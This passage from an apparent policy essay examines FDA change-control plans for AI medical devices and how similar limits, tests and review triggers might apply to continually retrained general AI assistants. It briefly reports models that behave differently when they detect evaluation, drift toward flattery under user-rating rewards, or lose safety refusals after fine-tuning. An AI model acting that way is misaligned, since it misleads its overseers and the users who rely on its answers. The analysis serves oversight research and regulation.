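The remaining part of a plan is the impact assessment, in which the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The maker compares the device with each change made separately against the unchanged device, and explains how the tests in the protocol control the risks it has identified, including physical harm and bias against particular groups of patients. It also considers how one change might affect another, and what would happen if it made all of them. The maker has to consider the whole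 product, because a faster image-processing model, for instance, might affect the hardware it controls or another software function that uses its output.

The FDA lets makers refer to their ordinary risk assessment in the impact assessment, but advises against using it as a substitute. The impact assessment has to describe versions of the device that don't exist yet, which an ordinary assessment of the current device doesn't cover.

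If a plan lists *n* independent changes and the maker can adopt any selection of them, there are 2ⁿ possible versions of the device. Three changes give eight versions, and ten give 1,024. The FDA asks for a comparison for each change and an account of their combined effect. For ten changes, that means 11 main comparisons and a discussion of how the changes interact. This is manageable only if the list is short or most of the changes have little to do with one another, which is a good reason for the agency's advice to keep the number of changes small.

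### What the FDA decides

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing submission, under the usual standard for the type of device. The agency must find that the device, including each planned change, either has a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness or is substantially equivalent to an existing product. A company can ask for feedback on a draft plan before it applies, which the agency strongly encourages for high-risk and implantable devices, but this feedback doesn't authorise anything. A maker can also add a plan to a product already on sale by filing a new submission.

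A plan depends on the maker's quality system, the procedures by which it designs, checks and documents its products. By law, the FDA must refuse a plan in a premarket approval application if the company's manufacturing methods or controls don't meet quality-system rules. With a 510(k), the agency can withhold clearance if it finds a substantial likelihood that the company's failure to follow those rules will create a serious risk to health. These requirements make sense when a company will check its own updates, because a sound protocol does little good if the people carrying it out keep poor records or ignore failed tests.

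### The path for a single update

Before installing a retrained model, the monitor's manufacturer checks whether the change is on the plan's list, and then whether it followed the methods and met the specifications in the protocol. In the FDA's example, the change passes both checks because false alarms fell significantly and sensitivity stayed within the margin. The company records the change and its reasoning, updates the labelling, informs users and releases the new version without filing anything with the FDA.

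If the change isn't on the list, the company follows the ordinary rules on device modifications, which may not require a submission if the change is small enough. If the company makes a listed change in a way the plan didn't describe, it will probably need a submission, because the plan contains only significant changes. The ventilator company faced this situation when it had to switch to a different reference standard.

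When an update fails its tests, the maker should withhold it and record the failure. The FDA allows another round of testing only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan itself. A fault in the testing equipment might qualify. Without this limit, a company could repeat the test until a weak update passed by luck.

A maker that wants to release a change its plan doesn't cover can apply for authorisation of the modified device, a revised plan, or both. It can also skip a change the plan lists, or file an ordinary submission for it, and the FDA doesn't count either choice as a deviation. Releasing a significant change in breach of the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and so illegal to sell. If a maker believes its departure from the plan is too minor to matter, the FDA strongly encourages it to discuss this with the agency first.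 But the initial judgement is left to the maker, which has a commercial interest in deciding that no submission is necessary.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show where it draws the line. All six devices have an authorised plan.

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
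| Skin-lesion software | Use on more phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a thermal camera, or a version for patients instead of clinicians |
| Ventilator software | Better settings for a specified group of patients at particular sites | The same improvement, tested against a different reference standard |
| Ultrasound assistant for shoulder scans | Higher sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in a subgroup of children |
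| X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of a collapsed lung |
| Cancer imaging system packaged with an imaging drug | Faster detection of lesions, with accuracy kept above a set level | A different dosing regimen, or patients outside the intended population |

A plan covers only the changes it lists, however well other changes perform in tests. The X-ray software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes, and the company trained it on the same images, but the company still has to apply for approval. The ultrasound assistant is already authorised for use in children, and its maker only wants to advertise that it now works better for some of them. That company must also apply, because its plan didn't include the claim.

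Retraining can produce an ability that nobody planned, as it did with the monitor. The manufacturer tried and failed to improve sensitivity, but noticed that the new model could predict instability. It can't promote the monitor for prediction under the existing plan, because the protocol has no methods for testing predictions. The FDA's example covers a company that wants to add a claim to its indications for use, but not one that notices an unexpected ability and releases the model without making a claim about it. That gap may not matter much for a specialised monitor, since the software can only sound an alarm. It would matter more for a product whose users could discover and exploit the new ability themselves.

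### A faster image and a different dose

In their webinar, the FDA officials used the last device in the table to explain the policy. A company sells an optical imaging system with a drug that patients take so that the system can image their tissue. As the images come in, an AI model highlights areas that may be cancerous for a clinician to examine. The plan lists only one change. The company may retrain the model to detect lesions faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity don't fall below a specified level. Specificity here means the share of healthy tissue that the model leaves unmarked.

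The company collects new images, retrains the model and tests it according to the protocol. The new model processes images 20% faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's, meaning that any difference falls within a range the company set beforehand as too small to matter. The company can therefore install the update without a new submission. The plan limits changes in accuracy but not in speed, so a 5% speed gain might also have passed, and a 50% gain would have failed if it had made the model miss more cancers.

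If the company later wants to sell a version for use with a different dosing regimen of the drug, it needs a new submission, even if the code is almost identical. A different dose could change how tissue looks in the images, so the earlier tests might no longer show how often the model misses a lesion. Patients would also face any risks from the new dose, and the guidance on AI change plans doesn't cover changes to the drug.

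The guidance adds a case that the officials left out of the webinar, in which the company wants to deploy a model that uses data from patients outside the intended population. The company again has to apply. In this example the agency is lenient about how the software reaches its answer but strict about the conditions in which people use it. The approach works because the company can list those conditions: a type of camera, a drug at a certain dose and a defined group of patients.

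### Changes that software makes by itself

The guidance also applies to adaptive models. The FDA calls a change automatic if software puts it into effect, and manual if any step requires a person's input, review or decision. It commits only to considering automatic changes. Because they are more complex, it will take into account the device's benefits and risks, the particular change, and its own experience of reviewing such plans. It suggests that makers "establish boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates", and recommends that they discuss proposed automatic changes with the agency before applying.

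The FDA doesn't give an example of such a boundary, but a simple one might let a monitor adjust its alarm threshold to each hospital only between two fixed values. The company could test the device at both ends of the range and at several points between them, and would then know fairly well how every permitted version behaves. This wouldn't work for a neural network that is free to change all its weights, because it has far too many possible versions to test in advance. The company would have to test the actual versions as they appear.

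An automatic update must still follow the rest of the plan, which is difficult without people. Testing the monitor requires new cases with reliable answers, and clinicians may need time to agree on them. The FDA's questions to makers allow for some automation. The agency asks whether a company will automate any of its methods for establishing the reference standard, and it also asks about automated checks on data quality. A company that retrains once a year can have staff do this work. For daily updates, software would have to do most of it, and the company would have to show that this software is also reliable.

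When a device learns from live use, its own warnings can also distort the data it learns from. Suppose the monitor correctly warns that a patient is becoming unstable, and a nurse intervenes in time for the patient to recover. The record then shows an alarm with no crisis after it. If the software treats this as a false alarm, it will learn not to warn in the cases where its warnings help most. A developer who reviews the records might notice the problem and correct the labels. If the learning is fully automatic, the developer would have to plan for the problem in the protocol.

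Local updates can also be hard to test, because a small hospital may not see enough patients with a rare condition. The company could test the hospital's version on patients from elsewhere, but those patients may not share the features that made a local version desirable.

### How other countries handle planned changes

Regulators outside the United States have taken up the idea to different degrees. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025) reports that a conference panel that year covered its "burgeoning global adoption". Canada is closest to the American model. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine-learning devices lets a maker include a similar change plan in its licence application. In October 2023, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency joined the FDA in publishing five guiding principles for such plans.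 The UK agency has moved more slowly on its own rules, and its 2022 roadmap for software regulation listed adaptive AI as a subject for future work. Japan amended its device law in 2019 so that a maker can have the regulator confirm a plan in advance, then notify the regulator when making a change. The European Union's device regulations have no direct equivalent, and a maker usually takes a significant change back to the organisation that certified the product. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is closer to the American model. If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, changes that its provider determined in advance and documented for the initial assessment don't count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment.

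### What companies have done under the plans

By December 2024 the FDA had already reviewed marketing submissions that contained change plans, most of them for devices built on machine learning. It is hard to count the authorised plans exactly. The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe its plan, but a company using the 510(k) route can file a statement instead of a summary, and then has to supply the information only when someone asks. A search of published summaries can therefore miss some plans. The total also depends on whether the count includes devices without AI, which section 515C also covers, and whether it treats several authorised versions of one product as one or several.

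Even a perfect count would show only how often the FDA had given permission in advance, not how many updates companies had released under their plans or whether patients were better off as a result. Each company documents its updates in its own quality system, and the agency may not see a summary until the company's next marketing submission. Users can learn about individual updates from the labelling, but to judge the policy as a whole, researchers would need to compare updates made under plans with updates the FDA reviewed individually, and see which more often caused harm or had to be withdrawn.

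There is even less experience with devices that learn by themselves. When the final guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked. The FDA may have authorised an adaptive device in the two years since, but none of its six published examples describes one. In each example, the manufacturer develops and tests the change, then decides whether to release it.

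Device regulation therefore offers a narrower precedent than one might expect from the guidance. Regulators and companies have experience with planned retraining, in which the maker's staff choose the data, run the tests and can stop a bad update before it reaches a patient. The FDA has left open the possibility of a device that learns from its own patients and installs the resulting updates without human review, but there is no comparable public record of how such a device would perform.

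## Setting limits on change for a model with no single use

The FDA's hypothetical manufacturers could write change plans because each device had a single intended use. For example, the intended use of the X-ray software that flags misplaced feeding tubes determines what kind of images it receives and which patients they come from. Each image has a correct answer because the tube is either misplaced or not. The software can make only two kinds of error, missing a misplaced tube or raising a false alarm, so the company knows which errors to count.

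Retraining might change millions of weights, but as long as the use stays the same, the company can describe the accuracy of any new version with two numbers, sensitivity and specificity. The change envelope includes every version for which both numbers are high enough. Each additional X-ray machine or group of patients adds another pair of numbers, and the company can list all of these pairs before retraining.

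Ferrario and Hatherley offer a general version of this idea. They describe a system by a list of properties, such as accuracy, robustness and security, each with an agreed measure, then sort the combined results into a few levels. In their simplest example, the only property is accuracy, and the boundaries between levels are at 0.68 and 0.9. Accuracy can vary freely above 0.9, but a fall below that line signals that the system no longer fits its requirements as well. They prefer levels to a continuous scale because small fluctuations on a continuous scale could trigger repeated reassessments, although a system hovering around 0.9 would have the same problem. The provider chooses the properties and has to justify them by the system's intended purpose, so for a model without one, there is no obvious limit to what the list should include.

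### What one update can change

A general assistant receives whatever people type or upload. Its users include children and engineers, and they ask about tax, chemistry and loneliness in dozens of languages. Many of their questions have no correct answer to score against, and the possible harms range from a spoiled meal to a cyberattack. A developer can run a thousand tests and get a thousand numbers, compared with the X-ray company's two, but it still has no good reason to think those tests cover everything that matters.

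The abilities those tests measure also share weights, so training that improves one can alter another. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), for example, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 further on ordinary, harmless instruction-following examples. Both models became more willing to comply with harmful requests, although the training was not meant to change that behaviour.

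Medical devices can lose some of the advantage of having a single use when a hospital connects them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, describes a hypothetical hospital with AI systems from four vendors. One system scores the risk of surgery, a second uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor retrains its model under a declared change plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The same score now refers to a different mix of patients, so the ward alarm may get worse even though nobody has changed it. Each plan covers only one product, so none covers the combination. A general model always has this problem, because thousands of companies build products on it and the developer doesn't know what most of them have assumed about its behaviour.

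CERRE concludes that European rules about modification depend on an initial assessment that defines a system's intended purpose, and that general-purpose systems have no such assessment. A regulator could still limit how such a model changes, but it would have to limit something other than performance at a single job. The four main candidates are the learning process, measured behaviour, dangerous capabilities and deployment.

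### Limits on the learning process

A regulator could restrict how the developer trains the model. The taxonomy by Afdideh and colleagues is useful for describing such restrictions because its six criteria include a technique's goal, the data it needs and the type of model it suits. A plan could fix most of these in advance. For example, it might allow only weight updates that are based on consenting users' conversations and confined to a small added module that the developer can remove.

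The developer can measure compliance from its training code and logs, and some limits come with a mathematical guarantee. In the simplest form of training, each step moves the weights by the learning rate η times a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction of the adjustment. If the developer caps the gradient's length at *G*, then after *T* steps the weights are at most η*GT* from where they started. With a learning rate of 0.000001, a cap of 1 and 1,000 steps a week, they can move at most 0.052 in a year.

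This measures the distance between two lists of weights, which is a poor guide to the difference in behaviour. For instance, GPT-6 Astra greatly raised a much smaller model's mathematics score by changing very few of its weights. Limits on computation have a similar weakness. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training would have, so the choice of training data may matter more than the length of training.

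The taxonomy's boundaries also show what a process limit can miss. Afdideh and colleagues leave out filters on a model's output, and they treat a change in the reward as part of the goal and data instead of as a separate mechanism. Composer's habit of avoiding risky edits came from its reward, so a limit on data, computation and the choice of weights would not have prevented it. A plan would need to name the reward and treat any revision of it as a change.

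### Limits on measured behaviour

A developer could instead promise that each new version will score close to the reference version on a fixed set of tests. This is the nearest equivalent to a device's acceptance criteria. The tests might cover factual accuracy, refusal of dangerous requests, unnecessary refusals, and the tendency to agree with users who are wrong.

The limits need to apply to each category separately, because an average can hide a serious decline. Suppose the tests cover 20 subjects with equal weight. If 19 improve by one point and medical advice falls by 15, the average still rises by 0.2 points. For some traits, such as warmth or political tone, neither direction of change is clearly better, so the limit has to apply to both.

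Behavioural limits catch only the changes that someone tests for. A model could become worse at explaining Portuguese tenancy law, or more discouraging to people who ask about changing careers, and remain within every margin. Developers can add tests when they learn of such problems, but by then users have already encountered them. A model that detects an evaluation may also behave differently outside it.

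### Ceilings on dangerous capabilities

A developer can't list every behaviour worth preserving, but it might set capability ceilings for the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe. A capability ceiling is a level of skill that no update may reach, such as being able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities without help. Most frontier developers already test for such abilities.

To measure a model's ceiling, the most it can do, testers have to give it good tools, careful instructions and plenty of computation. Even then, Goemans and colleagues explain, they may underestimate it. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A government could also combine a model with classified data or specialised equipment that the developer has never had, which Goemans and colleagues call "asset gain".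 Developers are therefore moving from estimating the most a model can do to estimating what a person with given resources could get from it in a given time. These estimates depend on the assumed resources, which also change after release.

A ceiling also does not limit changes that stay below it. An update could make an assistant flatter its users or give worse medical advice without bringing it any closer to designing a weapon. And if the reference version already exceeds the ceiling, the ceiling no longer restricts anything. The developer then relies on filters and refusals to prevent misuse, so the plan has to protect those safeguards from change.

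### Limits on deployment

The last kind of limit covers who can use the model, which tools it can operate and what it may do without a person's approval. A plan might let an assistant learn from conversations but forbid it to make payments or run code on outside computers. These limits are the easiest to check, since access controls either permit an action or block it, and logs record what happened. They resemble the FDA's conditions on cameras and drug doses.

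Limits on an assistant's permissions and tools don't limit what people do with its answers. CERRE describes a company that gives a general assistant to all its employees. Human resources staff start by asking it to summarise CVs, and later ask it to compare candidates systematically, though they still rank the candidates themselves. The assistant now influences hiring, which the EU treats as a high-risk use, even though nobody has granted a new permission or installed a new tool. An assistant that can plan and act by itself might enter a high-risk area while pursuing a broader task, even if nobody decided to use it there.

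### An illustrative plan for a weekly updated assistant

The following example plan is for an imaginary general assistant that its developer retrains every week on conversations with users. The numbers illustrate how specific a plan would have to be, but no evidence establishes that they are the right ones. "Points" are percentage points, and every comparison is with the reference version.

| Part of the plan | Limit |
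|---|---|
| Permitted data | Conversations from adults who have opted in, at least 14 days old. No single account supplies more than 0.01% of the examples. No health records, and no conversations that the safety filters flagged |
| Learning process | Training changes only a small removable module. Each update uses at most 0.02% of the original training computation, and all updates together at most 0.5%. The reward formula stays fixed |
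| Helpfulness and accuracy | No fall of more than 1 point in any of 40 subjects or 2 points in any of 25 languages |
| Safety behaviour | Refusal of dangerous requests falls by no more than 0.5 points, and unnecessary refusals rise by no more than 2 points |
| Agreement with users' false claims | Rises by no more than 1 point |
| Capability ceilings | On tests of biological, cyber and autonomous research skills, the score rises by no more than 3 points and stays below a fixed ceiling. Testers give the model tools and ten times the usual computation |
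| Deployment | The company's own chat product, with web search and document editing. No payments, no code outside an isolated computer and no new tools |
| Events that stop learning | A score above any ceiling, two failed updates in a row, evidence that someone has planted data, a serious incident with a plausible link to an update, or a monitoring failure of more than 24 hours |
| Expiry | After 26 updates or six months, whichever comes first, the developer repeats the full safety evaluation and applies for a new plan |

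Suppose the reward depends partly on whether users mark an answer as helpful. People tend to like agreement, so the assistant gradually becomes more agreeable. The reference version endorsed 6% of the false claims in the test. The fourteenth update endorses 7.2%, and the developer has to withhold it, even though it is only 0.2 points worse than the thirteenth and users rate it more highly. If the next attempt also fails, learning stops until the developer finds the cause. Fixing the problem will probably require changing the reward, which the plan does not allow without permission.

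The expiry date addresses a difficulty that Afdideh and colleagues identify. They distinguish updates on a fixed schedule, or across a known set of tasks, from open-ended learning on a stream of new data. A company can specify the first two in advance. Open-ended learning, they write, exceeds the limits a change plan can set in advance, and may need closer monitoring instead. A weekly schedule doesn't remove the problem, because the developer knows when the assistant will learn but not what it will learn. An expiry date at least divides the open-ended process into short periods, each starting with a fully tested system. A developer that used its whole computing allowance every week would reach the overall cap after 25 updates, one week before the plan expired.

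The plan would still permit many changes that nobody has considered. For example, no line in the table would prevent the assistant from becoming more persuasive about politics. A developer could add one, but the regulator would be approving only a list of the risks people had thought of. The X-ray company's two error rates come much closer to covering everything its software can get wrong.

### What triggers a new review in European law

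The EU AI Act's exception for predetermined changes to learning systems is in the fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 43*. It applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Any other change to such a system requires a new conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) if the provider didn't foresee the change in the original assessment and the change either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

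It is uncertain how specifically the provider has to describe its changes in advance. The illustrative plan above sets out how far performance may fall, but not what the assistant will learn. CERRE reads the exception fairly generously, as covering learning from user interactions if the provider anticipated the resulting performance changes and they remain within the limits of the risk assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes these systems as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording fits a recruitment tool that gets better at ranking candidates, but poorly fits an assistant that acquires a new function. Even for medical devices, Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* calls the combined effect of the AI Act and the device regulation unclear.

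Many small updates could avoid this trigger. Updates within the predetermined limits don't set it off, however many there are. The provider judges separately whether each update outside those limits affects compliance, so a long series of minor changes might never include one that does. CERRE suggests that the EU's AI Office could require a periodic check on whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it would weigh this against the extra burden on companies. The paper's concern about accumulation is more notable because it generally favours leaving routine updates alone and appeared in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

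CERRE also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, and a broad one leaves more room for later changes. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including employment and education, Article 43 has providers carry out the assessment without an outside body, so a company can write and approve its own limits on later changes. The FDA, by contrast, has to agree to a device maker's plan before the maker can use it.

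The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk obligations. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's summary, notes that a system already on the market when those obligations begin to apply will have to comply only if its design later changes substantially, and that the regulation doesn't define a substantial change. A company with an older product therefore has a reason to improve it in small steps.

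A general assistant isn't normally a high-risk system, so most of this doesn't apply to it. The Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models, and in July 2025 the Commission explained when they apply to someone who modifies such a model. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). The threshold of one-third of the original model's computation is only an indication of such a change. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives fallback thresholds of one-third of 10²³ operations, or one-third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

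Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. A company that updated its model every week, using 1% of the original training computation each time, would pass the threshold in the thirty-fourth week if the Commission added the updates together, but would never pass it if the Commission counted them separately.

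More importantly, the threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that any further training by the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never produces a new model. The developer of a weekly updated assistant could therefore retrain it for years, and no amount of computation would trigger a new review, though the developer's existing obligations would continue.

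For models with systemic risk, the EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap. The code is voluntary, and its 2025 text commits signatories to give the AI Office a report on each such model and update it when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons include material changes in the model's capabilities or tendencies through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. If a signatory is making the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. A series of small updates might never include a "material" one, but signatories must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or one of a few other exceptions applies. A model updated weekly would be hard to describe as unchanged, and splitting a change into smaller updates doesn't delay the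 deadline.

### California's law and the companies' own rules

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A rule that adds up small updates would satisfy the wording, and so would one that considers each update separately. The law does add the computing power used in later training to the original total when it determines whether a model is large enough to regulate, but it doesn't require developers to add up modifications in the same way.

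The companies' own frameworks used to include numerical thresholds for re-evaluating a model. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective computation (a measure that also counts better algorithms) and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the versions in force during 2025, used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The time limits in both would have applied to a model updated weekly, however small each update was.

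Later versions of companies' safety frameworks rely more on judgement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework provides for another risk assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around risk reports that it publishes every three to six months. The reports cover the company's models together, so small updates can't postpone them, but several months of updates can reach users between reports. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates that bring unexpected and significant increases in capability, as well as changes in deployment that make an earlier safety report inapplicable. But a company has to test an update to learn that it has unexpectedly increased a capability, so the rule works only if something else prompts the test.

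These company triggers also respond mostly to improvement, because the frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes. A model that becomes better at biology may need another evaluation, but one that becomes more flattering or less accurate usually won't, unless the decline weakens a safeguard the company relies on. A device maker has to watch for decline as well as improvement, and the monitor's plan permits fewer false alarms only if sensitivity doesn't fall. The Code of Practice is closer to the device approach because it mentions a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

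Scheduling reviews by date is the simplest way to ensure that a series of small updates gets reviewed. A regulator can also require review when the total change since the reference version reaches a limit, if it measures the right kind of change. If review depends on whether a single change is significant, a company can easily avoid it without intending to, because its engineers release improvements as they finish them and each one may be too small to count.

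### Whether narrower uses would restore the envelope

Regulators could refuse to accept "general-purpose" as an intended use and require developers to name each permitted use. A developer would then know the inputs, the users and the likely errors, and could write a change plan much as a device maker does. For example, software that only summarises discharge letters for one hospital group could have such a plan even if it used a frontier model.

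Limiting a general model to a named use works where the company enforces the limit. Naming a use is much easier than confining a product to it, as CERRE's example of the human resources staff shows. The Omnibus keeps a provision that excuses the original provider of an AI system from helping a company that turns it into a high-risk one, as long as the provider clearly specified that nobody should do so. A sentence in the documentation can therefore settle who is legally responsible without affecting what people use the product for. To restore device-like limits, the developer would have to reject requests outside the named use, restrict the inputs and remove tools. Customers would then lose the flexibility that made them choose a general model.

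A long list of permitted uses makes each update harder to approve. If one set of weights serves 50 uses, every weekly update has to pass the tests for all 50, and a gain in one use can cause a failure in another. If each update had an independent 1% chance of failing the tests for any given use, it would pass all 50 only about 61% of the time. The developer could loosen the margins, but each use would then have weaker protection than it would in a specialised product.

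A better compromise is to separate the general model from the parts that learn. The developer would release the general model in fixed versions, and each specialised product would have its own small module of extra weights, which could learn within a plan written for that product. The hospital's module would be trained and tested on discharge letters, and removing it would restore the original model. Afdideh and colleagues note that removable modules make it comparatively simple to document how to undo a change. People could still use the fixed model for anything, and its developer would test each new version before release, as it does now.

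Confining learning to one product limits the benefits of continual learning. What the module learns from discharge letters can't help the same model write a legal brief or fix a program. For Patel, much of the promise of continual learning is that a model could gather experience from every job it does and apply it elsewhere. A developer that wants this has to let lessons from one use change the model's behaviour in others, and it can then no longer rely on an intended use to decide which behaviours to test.

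## Testing each update before it takes effect

A device maker with a change plan checks its own updates, so the FDA recommends testing rules that make a bad update less likely to pass by luck or wishful thinking. A developer of general AI could adopt most of these rules, but would have to apply them far more often and to much less established tests.

### What the device rules prevent

Device makers withhold test data from their developers, as the FDA recommends, so that test scores don't overstate how well a device will work on new patients. A model can memorise the cases it trains on, which inflates its score if it is tested on them. Developers can also fit a model to a test set unintentionally, for example by trying twenty versions and keeping the one that scores best.

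Setting acceptance criteria in advance stops a company from choosing its measure of success after seeing the results. If it measures 20 things, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look better, and the company could advertise that one. The FDA also wants to know beforehand how the company will choose its sample size and how it will handle missing data and cases that broke the study's rules.

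To show that an update improves a measure, the company runs a superiority test. For measures that should stay the same, it runs a non-inferiority test to show that the new version isn't worse by more than a set margin. Both tests start from the assumption that the update is unacceptable, so testing it on too few patients makes it more likely to fail.

Withholding a failed update, instead of testing it again, also makes a bad update less likely to pass by luck. A bad update with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests.

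### How small losses add up

The FDA recommends comparing each update with the original device as well as the last version. The illustrative plan, in which an assistant is updated weekly, shows why. Suppose each update may score up to 0.5 points below its predecessor on refusing dangerous requests. Over a year, 52 updates could lose a total of 26 points without breaking the rule. If every update must stay within 0.5 points of the reference version, the total loss can't exceed 0.5 points.

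A loss of 26 points is the worst case, because every update would have to lose the full margin allowed. Random gains and losses would partly cancel out. But a badly designed reward pushes a model in the same direction with every update, as happened when Composer drifted towards asking questions instead of editing code.

Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it under a rule that each update had to improve either sensitivity or specificity, and neither could fall by more than 5 points. The simulated company proposed models that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, then swapped the two measures for the next update. Each model passed when compared with its predecessor, but every pair of updates left both measures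 1.25 points lower. When the rule compared updates only with the latest approved version, the device ended up significantly worse on both.

Comparing updates only with the original doesn't work well either. In another simulation, the proposed models improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately declined and recovered. The original soon became an easy standard to meet, so this policy performed much like one that approved everything.

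Even with both comparisons, a series of small losses can erase earlier gains. Suppose the assistant's accuracy on medical questions rises from 80% to 90%, and then each update loses 0.5 points. Every version is within 0.5 points of its predecessor and no more than 0.5 points below the reference version, so accuracy can fall to 79.5% over 21 updates. Feng and colleagues prevent this by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. This approach is compatible with the FDA's guidance, in which the agency asks how a company will compare an update with "previously validated versions, including the original version". However, the stricter policies reject some good updates. In the simulation with alternating progress, the policy that compared candidates only with the latest version gave the best average performance, because its statistical thresholds were less demanding.

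A developer also has to measure these differences precisely enough to enforce the limit. Suppose both versions are about 90% accurate, and the developer wants to show that the new one is no more than 0.5 percentage points worse. It accepts a 5% risk of passing a version exactly at the limit, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is as good as the reference version. If it tests the versions on separate sets of questions, it needs about 45,000 questions for each. If it uses the same questions for both, and exactly one version is right on 4% of them, it needs about 10,000. The illustrative plan's one-point limit needs only about 2,500 questions per subject, but the plan has 40 subjects, so the total is about 100,000.

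### How often a harmful update gets through

Suppose the developer proposes one harmful update a week for a year, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing the tests. The chance that at least one of the 52 reaches users is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, and on average 2.6 will.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If only five of the year's updates are harmful, the chance that at least one passes falls to 23%. The errors also may not be independent, because the tests can have the same blind spot every week. In the extreme case, there is a 95% chance that the tests catch every harmful update and a 5% chance that they catch none, though the average number that pass is still 2.6. The 5% figure normally describes an update right at the limit. Much worse updates pass less often, but one whose harm the tests don't measure can pass every time.

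The developer can make each test stricter with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false pass by the number of tests. A 5% risk for the year becomes about 0.1% for each weekly test, and the yearly limit holds even if the tests aren't independent. Each test would then need about two and a half times as many questions to keep the same chance of passing a good update.

If updates continue indefinitely, this approach eventually leaves so little allowance for each test that almost no update can pass. Feng and colleagues instead limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. Each test uses part of the allowance, which the company gets back when the test drops out of the window. In another version they propose, a company also regains allowance by proving that its product has improved. Their simulations used a limit of 0.2 expected bad approvals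 over about 15 rounds, which would be roughly 0.7 a year for the assistant that updates weekly. That might be tolerable for software in a dozen hospitals but not for a product with 100 million users.

These guarantees assume that the patients and the data source stay much the same. Feng and colleagues warn that if the ranking of versions keeps changing, even defining an error becomes difficult, because an approval that looks bad one month may look good the next.

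### Showing that a failure is rare

Device tests often measure common errors. Viz.AI's stroke-detection software, ContaCT, had an estimated sensitivity of 87%, so a few hundred scans could reveal a serious decline. A general assistant must also avoid much rarer failures, such as giving workable instructions for making a weapon.

The 3/*n* bound for sampling copies also applies to independent trials, so a developer needs about three million trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. If one trial fails, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total. An assistant that meets this standard and handles 100 million conversations a day could still fail up to 100 times a day.

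A large developer could run this many trials. If each takes 30 seconds, a thousand copies of the model would finish in about 25 hours. Checking the answers is harder. At one minute each, people would need 50,000 hours for every weekly update, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. The developer would have to use another model as the judge, and if that judge missed a fifth of failures at random, the number of trials would rise to 3.75 million. The FDA similarly asks whether errors in a reference standard might coincide with the device's own. A judge trained on data similar to the assistant's could overlook exactly the mistakes the assistant makes.

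The bound also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what users will ask. If the developer creates three million prompts by rephrasing 3,000 scenarios, the evidence may support a limit closer to one in a thousand. Attackers search for prompts that produce failures, so the bound doesn't apply to their success rate. It also doesn't hold if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. The developer can't simply add last week's trials to this week's, because that would assume the update hadn't changed the failure rate, which the test is meant to check.

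### Reusing and replacing test data

Good test data are expensive, so a developer that updates its AI every week will want to reuse them. But each result reveals something about the test set, and the developer may unintentionally tailor the next update to it. The FDA asks companies that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

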